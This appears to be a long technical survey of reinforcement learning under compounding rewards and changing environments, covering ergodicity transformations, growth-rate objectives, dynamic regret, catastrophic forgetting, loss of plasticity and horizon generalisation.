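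Discounting does not change which stake has the highest expected return. The expected reward in every round rises with α, so the expected discounted sum also rises with α for any discount factor. If the discount factor exceeds about 0.952, the expected discounted return from staking everything is infinite.

Average-reward reinforcement learning has the same problem, even though it is about the long run, because it takes the expected value before letting time go to infinity. The expected gain per round is still largest at full stake over any finite number of rounds. If time goes to infinity first, the average gain per round of an agent that stakes everything tends to zero, because the agent almost surely loses nearly all of its original 100 points and can't lose more than that. The two orders give the same result only if the reward process is ergodic, which this one isn't.

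### Learning a transformation of the returns

One remedy is to keep the learning algorithm and change its reward. An ergodicity transformation is a function h of wealth chosen so that the change in h has the same distribution in every round, however rich the agent is. The expected change in h then equals the average change along a single run, so an algorithm that maximises the expected change also maximises that average.

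For the coin-toss game, h is the logarithm, so the reward for a round becomes ln(new wealth) − ln(old wealth). If the agent stakes everything, the reward is +0.405 for heads and −0.511 for tails, and the average is now negative.

With this reward, PPO reached a median of 5,645 points and a mean of 15,883. A constant stake of 0.1 would give similar figures, so the agent seems to have staked less than the optimal amount. In some training runs it got stuck at a stake of zero. Baumann and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, but the growth curve has only one peak, so the cause is probably the training rather than the new reward.

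A designer who does not know how rewards compound can't write down the logarithm in advance. Baumann and colleagues therefore estimate h from data. They record a run, note how large the squared change in wealth tends to be at each level of wealth, and fit a smooth curve v(u) through these points. The transformation is

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

so that a change counts for less where changes are usually large. At full stake in the coin-toss game, the average squared change at wealth u is 0.205u², and the integral works out as about 2.2 ln x. The method recovers the logarithm apart from a constant factor, which makes no difference to the best policy. PPO trained on the estimated version reached a median of 17,517 points.

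In the coin-toss game, one recorded run is enough, because the same transformation suits every stake. In other tasks it may change with the policy, so Baumann and colleagues built a version of REINFORCE that estimates h again after every run. They tested it on two standard simulations and altered the physics between training and testing:

- In cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, they doubled the pole's length and the length of the test. The new version did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE.
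- In reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, they made one link half as long again. The new version coped, while the ordinary one ended up near the lowest possible score.

Each of these results comes from five runs. They are weak evidence about compounding because cart-pole gives 1 point for each step the pole stays up, so its rewards add instead of multiplying. The tests also measure robustness to altered physics, which the transformation might improve for reasons unrelated to compounding. The method cannot update the policy until a run ends. The transformation h depends only on the return so far, although the right one might also depend on the agent's state.

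The older field of risk-sensitive reinforcement learning also transforms returns, usually with an exponential function such as −e^(−bR), where R is the return and b > 0 sets the degree of caution. In the coin-toss game, Baumann and colleagues found that cautious settings always led to a stake of zero, and that risk-seeking settings soon produced numbers outside the range the computer could represent. The zero stakes make sense for this function. With b = 1, the best single bet is about 0.25 points whether the agent has 100 points or a million, so the best fraction to stake is close to zero across that range. A transformation can therefore make an agent cautious without giving it the right amount of caution for the way its rewards accumulate.

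### Adding a growth term to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, wanted a method that does not have to learn a transformation first. They mix the usual objective with the growth rate G along a single run:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted return + λG

At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 1 only growth counts.

Their theory starts from rewards that compound with a steady drift μ and random fluctuations of size σ. Growth along a run is then μ − σ²/2, averaged over the states in proportion to how often the agent visits them. The term σ²/2 is the growth lost to fluctuations. In the coin-toss game, μ is 0.05α and σ is 0.45α, so growth is roughly 0.05α − 0.101α², which peaks at a stake of α = 0.247, very close to the exact answer. Expected wealth depends only on μ, so maximizing it gives no reason to limit the stake.

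When rewards compound, the geometric mean of the growth factors estimates G. But it fails when returns can be negative, as they often are in reinforcement learning. Sheng and Baumann modify it by summing the rewards over a window of N steps and taking the Nth root of the total's absolute value, keeping the total's sign. They combine this estimate with multi-step Q-learning, which learns from N-step returns.

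The modified version differs somewhat from a growth rate. With N = 2, a window worth 100 points counts as 10, and one that loses 100 counts as −10. This shrinks large gains, which should discourage long shots, but it also shrinks large losses.

Sheng and Baumann tested N = 2 on Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and N = 5 on cart-pole. Every non-zero λ they tried beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning on Lunar Lander, and most did on cart-pole. Both the median and the mean score improved. Part of the gain may come from damping extreme rewards and making learning steadier, because the mean would probably fall if the growth term only traded average reward for reliability. On Lunar Lander, the two methods also differed in their windows, which overlapped in the baseline but not in the new method.

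Baumann and colleagues count cart-pole as non-ergodic because a dropped pole ends the run for good, while Sheng and Baumann call its rewards relatively ergodic. Their convergence proof assumes that the agent knows the growth rate exactly, and their framework assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps.

### Training over repeated decisions

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) change the length of the training episode but not the reward.

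In the first experiment, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one halves it with probability p and doubles it otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected value when p is below 0.53, but it makes wealth grow faster over a long run of decisions only when p is below 0.37. Agents trained using Q-learning and a small neural network, with one decision per episode, switched to the safe action near p = 0.53. When they made the decision several times in a row, with their wealth carried over, the switch moved towards 0.37.

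The other experiment resembles the coin-toss game. The agent chooses a fraction of its wealth to invest, and the investment either triples or shrinks to a fifth. If both results are equally likely, expected wealth is highest when the agent invests everything, but the Kelly criterion gives a fraction of 37.5 per cent. The agent picks its fraction once, the simulator applies it for up to 20 rounds, and the reward is final wealth minus initial wealth. Agents learned to invest all or nothing when each episode had one round, but came close to the Kelly fraction when episodes had more rounds.

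This is puzzling because repetition doesn't change which fraction maximises the expected reward. Investing everything for 20 rounds multiplies expected wealth by 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, and investing any smaller fraction multiplies it by less. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that the agent mostly experiences typical outcomes in training.

The arithmetic supports them. Almost two thirds of that expected wealth comes from episodes with at least 19 wins in 20, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. Each agent trained for 100,000 episodes, so it would see about two of these even if it always invested everything. Investing everything would leave it with less than it started with in about three quarters of all episodes.

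The remedy thus depends on the agent having too little data to estimate its own objective. An agent trained for a billion episodes would see as many as 20,000 of the lucky runs, which could pull it back towards investing everything. Even a few rare wins can do harm, and Baumann and colleagues attribute PPO's reckless stakes to a few very high returns during training. The number of rounds, the number of episodes and the strength of each update together determine how cautious the agent becomes, so a designer who chose them for other reasons would unintentionally set its attitude to risk.

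Verbruggen and colleagues also trained a single agent to bet well at every win probability. Its bets approached the Kelly fractions, but training was less stable and needed longer games and more episodes. Their experiments cover only these two toy problems. None of the three remedies has yet been tested on a task much harder than landing a simulated spacecraft, and the only tests in which rewards clearly compound are betting games with one decision to learn.

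### The dispute over ergodicity economics

These methods come from a research programme called ergodicity economics, which Peters and his colleagues present as a correction to mainstream economic theory. They argue that because a person lives through only one sequence of events, averaging over everything that might have happened needs a justification. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) places the burden of proof on anyone who uses an expected value, and likens the practice to assuming infinitely many parallel universes. Their alternative is to maximise growth over time.

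Mainstream economists can already avoid ruin in the coin-toss game by using expected utility theory, which assigns a utility to each amount of wealth and ranks gambles by their expected utility. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the best stake is 0.25, the same stake that maximises growth. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) generalises this match. It shows that a growth-maximiser behaves as if utility were proportional to wealth when gains add, and logarithmic when they multiply. Peters and his colleagues argue that the logarithm follows from the way wealth changes, while their critics see it as a description of one possible attitude to risk.

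*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) illustrates the difference with a standard investment problem. An investor with relative risk aversion c should put a fraction (μ − r)/(cσ²) of their wealth into a risky asset, where r is the return on a safe asset. Growth maximisation gives the same formula with c fixed at 1. In the coin-toss game, where unstaked wealth earns nothing, an agent with c = 2 stakes about 0.125 of its wealth. An agent with c = 0.5 stakes 0.5 of its wealth, and its typical wealth does not grow.

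The more cautious agent is not obviously making a mistake. At a stake of 0.25, it would have nearly an even chance of falling to half its starting wealth at some point. At 0.125, that chance drops to about one in eight, and its wealth still grows at three quarters of the rate it would at 0.25. Toda quotes Merton and Samuelson, who warned in 1974 against hoping that maximizing growth could replace every other utility function in the long run.

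Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs no parallel universes, because it only ranks probability distributions and nobody has to receive the average. They also give a case in which the process with the higher growth rate is plainly the worse choice. A person starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ instead. That rare loss is so large that B has the lower growth rate, yet B leaves more than 99.9 per cent of people with $10 million, while A leaves everyone with practically nothing.

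The example is an equally strong objection to logarithmic utility, which also ranks A first. It is persuasive because it lasts only three rounds. Over 100,000 rounds, only about one person in 22,000 would avoid the disaster in B. Growth over an endless run is a poor guide for an agent that plays too few rounds for the rare event to matter. Even in the coin-toss game, the best stake leaves an agent ahead only about 69 per cent of the time after 100 rounds, compared with 96 per cent after 1,000.

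Doctor and colleagues add that people care about what they can spend along the way as well as their final wealth. Toda asks how growth maximisation would handle an investor who earns, spends and saves over three periods, and doubts that ergodicity economics will produce an answer. He calls the programme pseudoscience because it makes so few testable predictions. That label is too strong for the growth rule itself, since Toda grants that its prediction for the investment problem can be tested.

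Experimental evidence on people is disputed too. In an experiment by Meder and others, people took different risks when gains were multiplied than when they were added. Baumann and colleagues cite this result as support for the growth account. Doctor and colleagues object that the experiment paid out only ten of the 312 rounds, chosen at random, while the analysis treated every round as if it were the only one. They suggest that people may simply have been warier of multiplied gambles because these are harder to work out.

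In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification, and argue that no general theory of risky decisions can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, respond that Ford and Kay misread the theory as covering only cases without measurable uncertainty. Peters, Baumann and all three researchers behind the repeated-decision experiments helped write this reply, so the work on reinforcement learning comes largely from one side of the dispute.

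### Choosing an objective for a machine

Baumann and colleagues think the growth account naturally suits machines, because a machine has no psychology from which to derive a utility function. But its designer still has goals, and these can call for different stakes. Doctor and colleagues quote a passage in which Peters himself accepts the expected value when many players take independent gambles and share the proceeds.

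Sharing wealth among even a few agents improves their results in the coin-toss game. If two agents stake everything on separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after each round, they lose about 0.2 per cent a round, compared with 5.1 per cent for an agent playing alone. Three agents gain 1.6 per cent, and a hundred gain 4.9 per cent, almost the full expected rate. The owner of a large trading fleet with pooled funds could therefore reasonably train each agent to maximise expected wealth, but the same policy would ruin a customer who bought one agent and gave it their savings.

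Economists and ergodicity economists would both tell that customer's supplier to change the reward, though for different reasons. PPO played the same game in both main experiments. With rewards in points, it learned a policy that lost almost everything, but with rewards in logarithms it learned one that multiplied its wealth more than fiftyfold. In both cases, gradient-based training followed the objective it was given, as far as noisy samples allowed. A larger network or more data would not have prevented the first agent's losses, because a better optimiser of expected wealth would have staked even more.

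## Learning while the environment changes

The odds in the coin-toss game never change, so an agent can learn the best stake once and keep it. If the chance of heads fell from 50 to 45 per cent, an agent that kept staking a quarter of its wealth, which used to be best, would see that wealth shrink by about 0.5 per cent a round. The agent would have to notice the change from its own results and adjust its stake.

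### A changing world or one too large to model

Some environments change, while others only seem to because the agent cannot observe or model everything that matters. *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times* (Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues, 2022) describes an environment made of several tasks that follow one another according to fixed probabilities. An agent that can observe the current task faces an ordinary Markov decision process. If the task is hidden, the same action in what looks like the same state can yield a high reward during one task and a low reward during another.

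Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argued in 2024 that real agents are usually in this position. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is so much larger than the agent that the agent cannot store the best policy, however long it learns. The agent should instead use its limited capacity for its current situation and revise its policy as the situation changes. Researchers call this tracking.

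Suppose a robot can remember directions to 10 of a building's 1,000 rooms, and works in the same 10 rooms for a month before moving to another 10. A robot that overwrites its directions at the start of each month can find its way almost all the time, while one with fixed directions can find only 1 per cent of the rooms. Overwriting helps even though the building never changes. With enough memory, the robot would not need to overwrite anything in this building, but under the hypothesis there is always a bigger building.

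Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this assumption in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They treat the agent as a small program running inside an environment that can carry out any computation. The environment contains the agent, so it always has more capacity than the agent. They propose an objective, interactivity, which favours behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past experience, and conclude that any agent that stops learning performs worse than it could.

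This conclusion depends heavily on the objective. In their experiments, interactivity measures how much lower an agent's prediction error is when it keeps learning than when it stops. The result does not show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as delivering parcels, must keep learning forever.

### Regret against a moving optimum

When the environment changes, no single policy stays best, so theorists use dynamic regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best policy for the environment at that step. No agent can do well if everything changes completely at every step, so theorists also assume that the step-to-step changes in rewards and transition probabilities add up to at most a budget B.

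*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) gives a simple argument for how much any learner must lose. Divide T steps into blocks of n steps, and pick a new best action for each block. Make the gap between good and bad actions about 1/√n, which is too small to detect reliably in n noisy trials. The learner then loses about √n per block, or T/√n in total. Each new block uses up about 1/√n of the budget, so the total change is T/n^(3/2). Setting this equal to B gives blocks of (T/B)^(2/3) steps and a dynamic regret of about

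B^(1/3) T^(2/3)

With a million steps and a budget of 1, the blocks are 10,000 steps long and the learner loses about 0.01 per step, ignoring constants.

*Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves a lower bound on regret with the same powers of B and T for reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The bound is proportional to (SAB)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3). *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) cites an algorithm whose regret exceeds this bound only by a factor of H^(1/3) and logarithms, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

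If the total change B is limited, the average loss per step falls towards zero, and taking a thousand times as many steps cuts it to a tenth. If the change never slows, B grows in proportion to the number of steps T, and the average loss never falls. At a change of 0.001 per step, for example, the average loss is about 0.1 after both a thousand steps and a billion. Making the change a thousand times slower cuts this loss only to a tenth.

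These limits apply to every learner, whether or not it uses gradient descent, but they assume that the changes are unpredictable. If cans become scarce every August, the robot can treat the month as part of the state and learn a single policy for the whole year.

A learner does not always need to know how much change to expect. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (2022) gives an algorithm that achieves the best possible growth rate for a noisy optimisation problem without being told the budget. Knowing the budget matters more, however, when rewards have little noise. The robot may then learn exactly how many cans a floor offers from a single visit, but a floor it no longer visits can improve without the robot finding out, so it has to keep checking. Each check takes time, and the right number of checks depends on how much change to expect. Zhang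 (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, proves that a single policy cannot match, for every budget, the policies that know the budget. In the noise-free case with A options, its loss grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4).

### The computation needed after one small change

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed may need a lot of computation to adjust. If a bridge near the goal closes, the best action can change in almost every state that leads to the bridge.

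Papadimitriou and Peng study the smallest possible change, which alters two transition probabilities for one action in one state. They prove that keeping the starting state's value up to date takes, in the worst case, an average time per change almost proportional to SAH. With a million states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a billion operations per change. The bound applies even if the agent only needs to tell whether the best achievable return is at least H/4 or at most H/100. The proof assumes a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

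Handling a new action takes much less computation. Papadimitriou and Peng show that after an action is added, an agent can update an approximate solution in time that depends on the horizon and the required accuracy, but not on the number of states. Changing an existing action can raise or lower the best achievable value, but adding one can never lower it.

These results suggest that when an environment changes, learning from scratch may be better than updating what was already learned. The algorithm with the regret bound above restarts its learning once enough change has built up. But the theorem describes specially built environments, and a neural network that generalises well might adjust its outputs for many related states at once.

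### When tasks take turns

Recent experience can also mislead an agent even when the environment is fixed. Riemer and colleagues study this problem using the mixing time, the number of steps it takes for the agent's distribution over states to come close to its long-run distribution from any starting state. They assume that every policy has one recurring set of states, so the environment contains no traps.

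If an agent spends τ steps on each of K tasks, it needs at least about τK steps to see them all. An agent that updates its policy sooner favours the tasks it has just seen. Riemer and colleagues prove that in a broad class of scalable environments, the mixing time grows at least as fast as some power of the number of states.

Riemer and colleagues also measured how long well-trained policies had to run before their average reward came close to its long-run value. In sequences of Atari games, this time grew in proportion to both the number of games and the time spent on each. Extrapolating to the common setup of six games with 50 million steps each, they estimate that an agent would need about 15 billion steps, or 50 rounds of all six games, to measure its average reward to within 5 per cent.

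A smaller experiment used REINFORCE to train an agent to reach goals in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. The agent learned to reach a single goal almost perfectly in 10,000 steps. When there were many goals and each stayed in place for a long time, it did little better than moving at random. A trainer with a simulator can avoid long stretches on one task by switching tasks after every episode, but a deployed agent usually has to take tasks in the order they come.

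### Forgetting old skills

Training on one task after another is especially hard for neural networks, because gradient descent changes parameters that older skills depend on. The resulting loss of those skills is called catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a network with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1, and for task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks. If the network has learned task A and has weights (1, 0), gradient descent on task B lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). This solves task B, but the output for task A falls from 1 to 0.5 because the gradient for task B contains no information about task A. If training keeps alternating between the tasks, the weights approach (1, −1), so the network forgets here because of the order of the data, not a lack of capacity.

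The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much each had forgotten with how well it did on the new task. The models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved a model's output probabilities from those of the original model.

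In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic. They traced it to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own answers as training data. A model can usually solve a task in several ways, and reinforcement learning strengthens those it already tends to use, while imitation trains it towards somebody else's wording.

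This protection can make learning slower. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to answer science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model adapted more slowly. The shift in the model's output probabilities did not fully predict forgetting. These experiments concern adapting a trained model to new tasks, so they are limited evidence about an agent that learns hundreds of tasks in a row.

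### Losing the ability to learn

A network can retain its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Psychologists reported this effect, now called loss of plasticity, around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrates it most thoroughly.

Their first test, Continual ImageNet, is a long series of tasks in which a network learns to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. One thousand image classes give about half a million pairs. For each task, the network was trained on 1,200 images and tested on 200 others. The tasks stay equally difficult on average, so falling scores mean the network is learning less well.

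In the second test, a network learned to recognise 5 classes, then 10, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old classes. The researchers compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. The remaining tests used PPO to teach a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk. The floor's friction either changed every 2 million steps or stayed constant.

| Test | Standard training | With continual backpropagation |
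|---|---|---|
| Continual ImageNet | Up to 88% correct on early tasks; near or below a linear model by task 2,000 | Stays able to learn |
| 5 to 100 image classes | Better than retraining at first; 5% lower accuracy by the end | No loss compared with retraining |
| Ant, changing friction | Good until the first change, then worse and worse | Little or no loss |
| Ant, constant friction | Improves for about 3 million steps; fails every episode after 20 million | Improves throughout |

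The last row is the most troubling for reinforcement learning because the environment did not change. As an agent improves, its behaviour changes the data it learns from, so its network has to keep adapting even when the environment is fixed. In the failing networks, weights grew, many units became almost inactive, and others became nearly redundant with one another. Some common techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the loss of plasticity worse.

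Continual backpropagation adds one operation to ordinary gradient descent. It keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. Every so often, the algorithm replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit has random incoming weights, so that it can learn something new, and outgoing weights of zero, so that adding it doesn't disrupt the network's output. The algorithm can't replace a new unit until a set number of updates have passed. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates.

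Dohare and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, kept the network improving on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks. Their conclusion that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component is therefore too strong as a general rule. The penalty was less successful with the ant, because it kept the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. Both the penalty and the random component are small additions to gradient descent that leave the network architecture unchanged.

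### Plasticity in language models

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether larger networks avoid plasticity loss. They trained transformers with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in turn. They used 5 billion tokens of each language before moving to the next, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned.

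At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster after more training on other languages. Later, every model became slower. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million parameters. The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline was roughly

0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. A tenfold larger model therefore lasts about 6.7 times as long. The researchers' more exact fit predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. They point out that these figures agree with earlier work, in which models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while larger ones showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

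Three small models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not the only cause. One of them declined more slowly on the mixture, though, taking 475 billion tokens to become worse than at the start, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the loss of plasticity but cannot prevent it. The evidence for the delay is good within the range they tested, but the evidence that it matters for the largest models is weaker, since those are far outside this range and the measured effect was small. The study did not find a single cause. Inactive units, large weights and attention heads that had stopped being selective each appeared in some models, but none consistently tracked the decline.

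*FIRE* (2026) found that resetting all of a language model's parameters before a second phase of training erased so much knowledge that the reset model did not beat the original, even though the original had lost plasticity. The study's own method, which resets the network only partly, worked better.

### Sutton's case for continual learning

Sutton thinks that continuing to learn during use is essential to intelligence. In "The Era of Experience" (2025), he and David Silver argue that imitating human data can improve AI only up to a point, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They imagine agents that learn over a long stream of experience instead of short, separate episodes, with rewards that come from measurable effects in the world.

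In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel later that year, Sutton objected that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they do not learn from events once they are in use. According to the blog post *Sutton's Big World Hypothesis*, he argued in a 2026 talk at MIT that the world is always larger and more complex than any dataset people can collect.

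If he is right, no amount of advance training is enough, because an agent will keep encountering local facts that its training left out, such as one customer's habits or last week's software change. That doesn't mean the agent has to store these facts in its weights.

### Adapting with fixed weights

A network with fixed weights can adapt if its actions depend on what it has recently observed. Suppose a can is behind one of two doors and switches doors with a 1 per cent chance before each step. An agent that always opens the same door finds the can half the time. An agent that follows the rule "stay after a success, switch after a failure" finds it 99 per cent of the time, forever. This agent updates its memory of the last result at each step but keeps the same rule.

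Language-model agents adapt through their context, which holds the instructions and recent events, and through notes they save in files. The theoretical case for continual learning is compatible with this. In the model of Lewandowski and colleagues, the agent has an internal state and a rule for updating it, and that state can be a memory file just as it can be a set of weights.

Context has practical limits, however. An agent that produces 50,000 tokens a day fills a million-token window in 20 days and then has to discard or summarise something. An agent can also fail to use information that is still in its context, as the web agents did when they lost track of their objective in long histories. Notes can preserve mistakes too, as when a restored agent follows the faulty plan that caused its first failure.

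Training in advance can still beat learning during deployment if the simulation is accurate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested heating and cooling controllers in three simulated buildings over a year. One agent, PEARL, had no prior training. It had three hours to collect data before the test and could update its model once a day. Another agent had trained for ten simulated years in the same building. The table gives the buildings' emissions under each agent, in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

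| Building | Simple rules | PEARL | Trained in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use, Athens | 68.1 | 46.7 | 45.5 |
| Office, Athens | 9.6 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.7 | 20.0 | 19.8 |

The agent trained in advance beat PEARL in every building, though only narrowly in two. The comparison favours the pre-trained agent because its simulator matched the test exactly. PEARL doesn't need a simulator, and an expert can need months to create an accurate one for a real building.

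Developers can also retrain a network periodically. Dohare and colleagues describe the usual practice as discarding the old network and training a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Retraining avoids forgetting and loss of plasticity, and it resembles the restarts in the near-optimal algorithms for changing environments. However, the network can't learn about a change until the next retraining. An agent retrained every six months can follow a slow change in how people use language, but it needs information in its context to deal with a supplier that changed its prices this morning.

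### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training combines the two approaches by temporarily changing a model's weights. Before it answers, the model takes a few steps of gradient descent on material from the task. Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter language model on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. The model trained on altered copies of those examples and solved 53 per cent of the public validation puzzles. The extra training raised accuracy as much as sixfold. Because the changes apply to only one puzzle, the model keeps its earlier knowledge but doesn't carry what it learns over to later puzzles.

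In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed nested learning, a method meant to make lasting changes to a network. It divides the network into parts that update at different speeds, so fast parts can absorb recent events while slow parts preserve older knowledge. Their test model, Hope, predicted text better than standard transformers of similar size. But in experiments by Dohare and colleagues, networks also did well on early tasks and failed only after hundreds or thousands more, so methods like nested learning need equally long tests.

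## Transfer to unfamiliar environments and the case for learned world models

An agent that keeps learning after deployment still has to act in a new environment before it has learned much about it. Its first actions there depend on transfer, the competence it brings from training.

A delivery robot could face three kinds of change. Its charger may be eight corridors away when it has only practised travelling one corridor to reach it. It may move to a building with the same kinds of doors and lifts but a different layout. Or it may do a familiar job without the simulator's resets, so that a fall down the stairs puts it permanently out of service. Handling one of these changes is weak evidence that the robot will handle the others, because longer routes, new layouts and irreversible mistakes require different knowledge.

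### From nearby goals to distant ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether a policy trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. Their central idea is planning invariance. A policy has this property if it takes the same action whether its goal is the final destination g or a waypoint w on the best route there:

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

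Suppose a robot always takes the best route to any goal within 10 metres, wherever it starts. For a goal 20 metres away, there is a waypoint about halfway along the best route. A planning-invariant robot heads for the distant goal as it would head for the waypoint, which it already knows how to reach. It therefore also takes the best route to goals 20 metres away, and by the same argument its range extends to 40 metres, 80 metres and beyond.

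One way to get this property is to train a network to estimate the distance d(s,g) from each state to each goal, and to choose the action that leaves the shortest distance. The network's structure forces the estimates to obey the triangle inequality

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

so going directly never looks longer than going by way of w. The distance may differ in the two directions, since it is easier to fall down a staircase than to climb it. Myers and colleagues prove that such a policy can be planning-invariant, and that if it is optimal for all nearby goals, it is optimal for all distant ones.

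The proof assumes that training covered every part of the environment, so it gives no guarantee for a robot in a part of a building it has never seen. Planning invariance is also useless unless the robot can reach nearby goals. For example, a robot that moves at random is perfectly invariant, because its actions don't depend on the goal.

Real networks make errors, so Myers and colleagues measure η, the share of an agent's success rate that remains when the distance doubles. If the agent always reaches goals at 10 metres and η is 0.8, it reaches 51 per cent of goals at 80 metres and 11 per cent at 10 kilometres. If η is 0.5, the figures are 12.5 and 0.1 per cent. A constant risk of failure per metre would cause a much steeper decline. An agent that reached 80 per cent of goals at 20 metres would then reach 41 per cent at 80 metres and practically none at 10 kilometres. Myers and colleagues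 assume, but do not prove, that η stays the same at every doubling.

In a simple navigation task, contrastive learning with a straight-line distance between internal representations had an η of about 0.5, while a method designed around the triangle inequality reached about 0.8. Apart from the random policy, methods that were closer to planning invariance also kept more of their success at longer distances. In a harder task, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on goals up to 10 metres away, then tested on more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the form of the distance estimate affected its performance, and no method generalised perfectly. The triangle-inequality method also generalised better than standard contrastive learning in a winding maze and with a humanoid, in tests at up to 50 metres.

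Training only on nearby goals avoids the harm that Zhou and colleagues traced to distant ones, but some distant goals can help if they contain new information. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) tested this in mazes where an agent must combine parts of several recorded runs to reach its goal. A model trained with TD learning can generate states beyond the end of any one run, and using these as some of the training goals improved success considerably, even in the largest maze. Generating extra goals from within the same runs made little difference. The useful goals showed how separate routes connect, which the original data did not show directly.

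In all these tests, the environment is familiar and only the combination of start and goal is new. The language model that improved on chains of eight arithmetic problems after training on chains of five is a similar case.

### Learning a new environment within one run

A robot that has memorised one building will be lost in the next. To prevent this, a trainer can put the robot in a different building in every episode without telling it which one. Suppose the charger is to the left of the lift in half the buildings and to the right in the other half. A robot that reads and remembers a sign in the lobby can turn the correct way every time, whereas one that always turns left is correct only half the time. Gradient descent on the average return therefore favours looking and remembering, even without instructions to do either. After training, the weights can stay fixed because the robot uses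 its memory to learn about each new building.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) showed in 2023 that large-scale reinforcement learning can produce an agent that adapts to unfamiliar tasks without any change to its weights. The agent, a transformer, was trained on a huge variety of generated 3D tasks. Given several tries at an unfamiliar task, it experimented, remembered the results and improved about as fast as people did.

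Minecraft, a video game about mining and building, tests a simpler form of the same ability because every episode takes place in a newly generated world with the same rules. Obtaining a diamond requires a long series of tools and materials and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) trained an agent called Dreamer to find diamonds from scratch, without human examples. Every trained copy found one within 100 million steps. Several other strong methods got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

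Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that an agent that does not know which environment it is in needs memory when two environments lead it through the same state but require different actions there. At the lift, the robot sees the same thing in both kinds of building. If its memory is also the same, it faces the Heaven or Hell problem again and must do badly in at least one kind of building, even though it has already passed a sign with the answer.

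The theorem also gives the minimum difference between the two memories. If a policy loses at most ε compared with the best policy in either building, the distributions of its memory at the lift must differ by at least

1 − ε/(ργᵗΔ) − ε/(ργᵘΔ)

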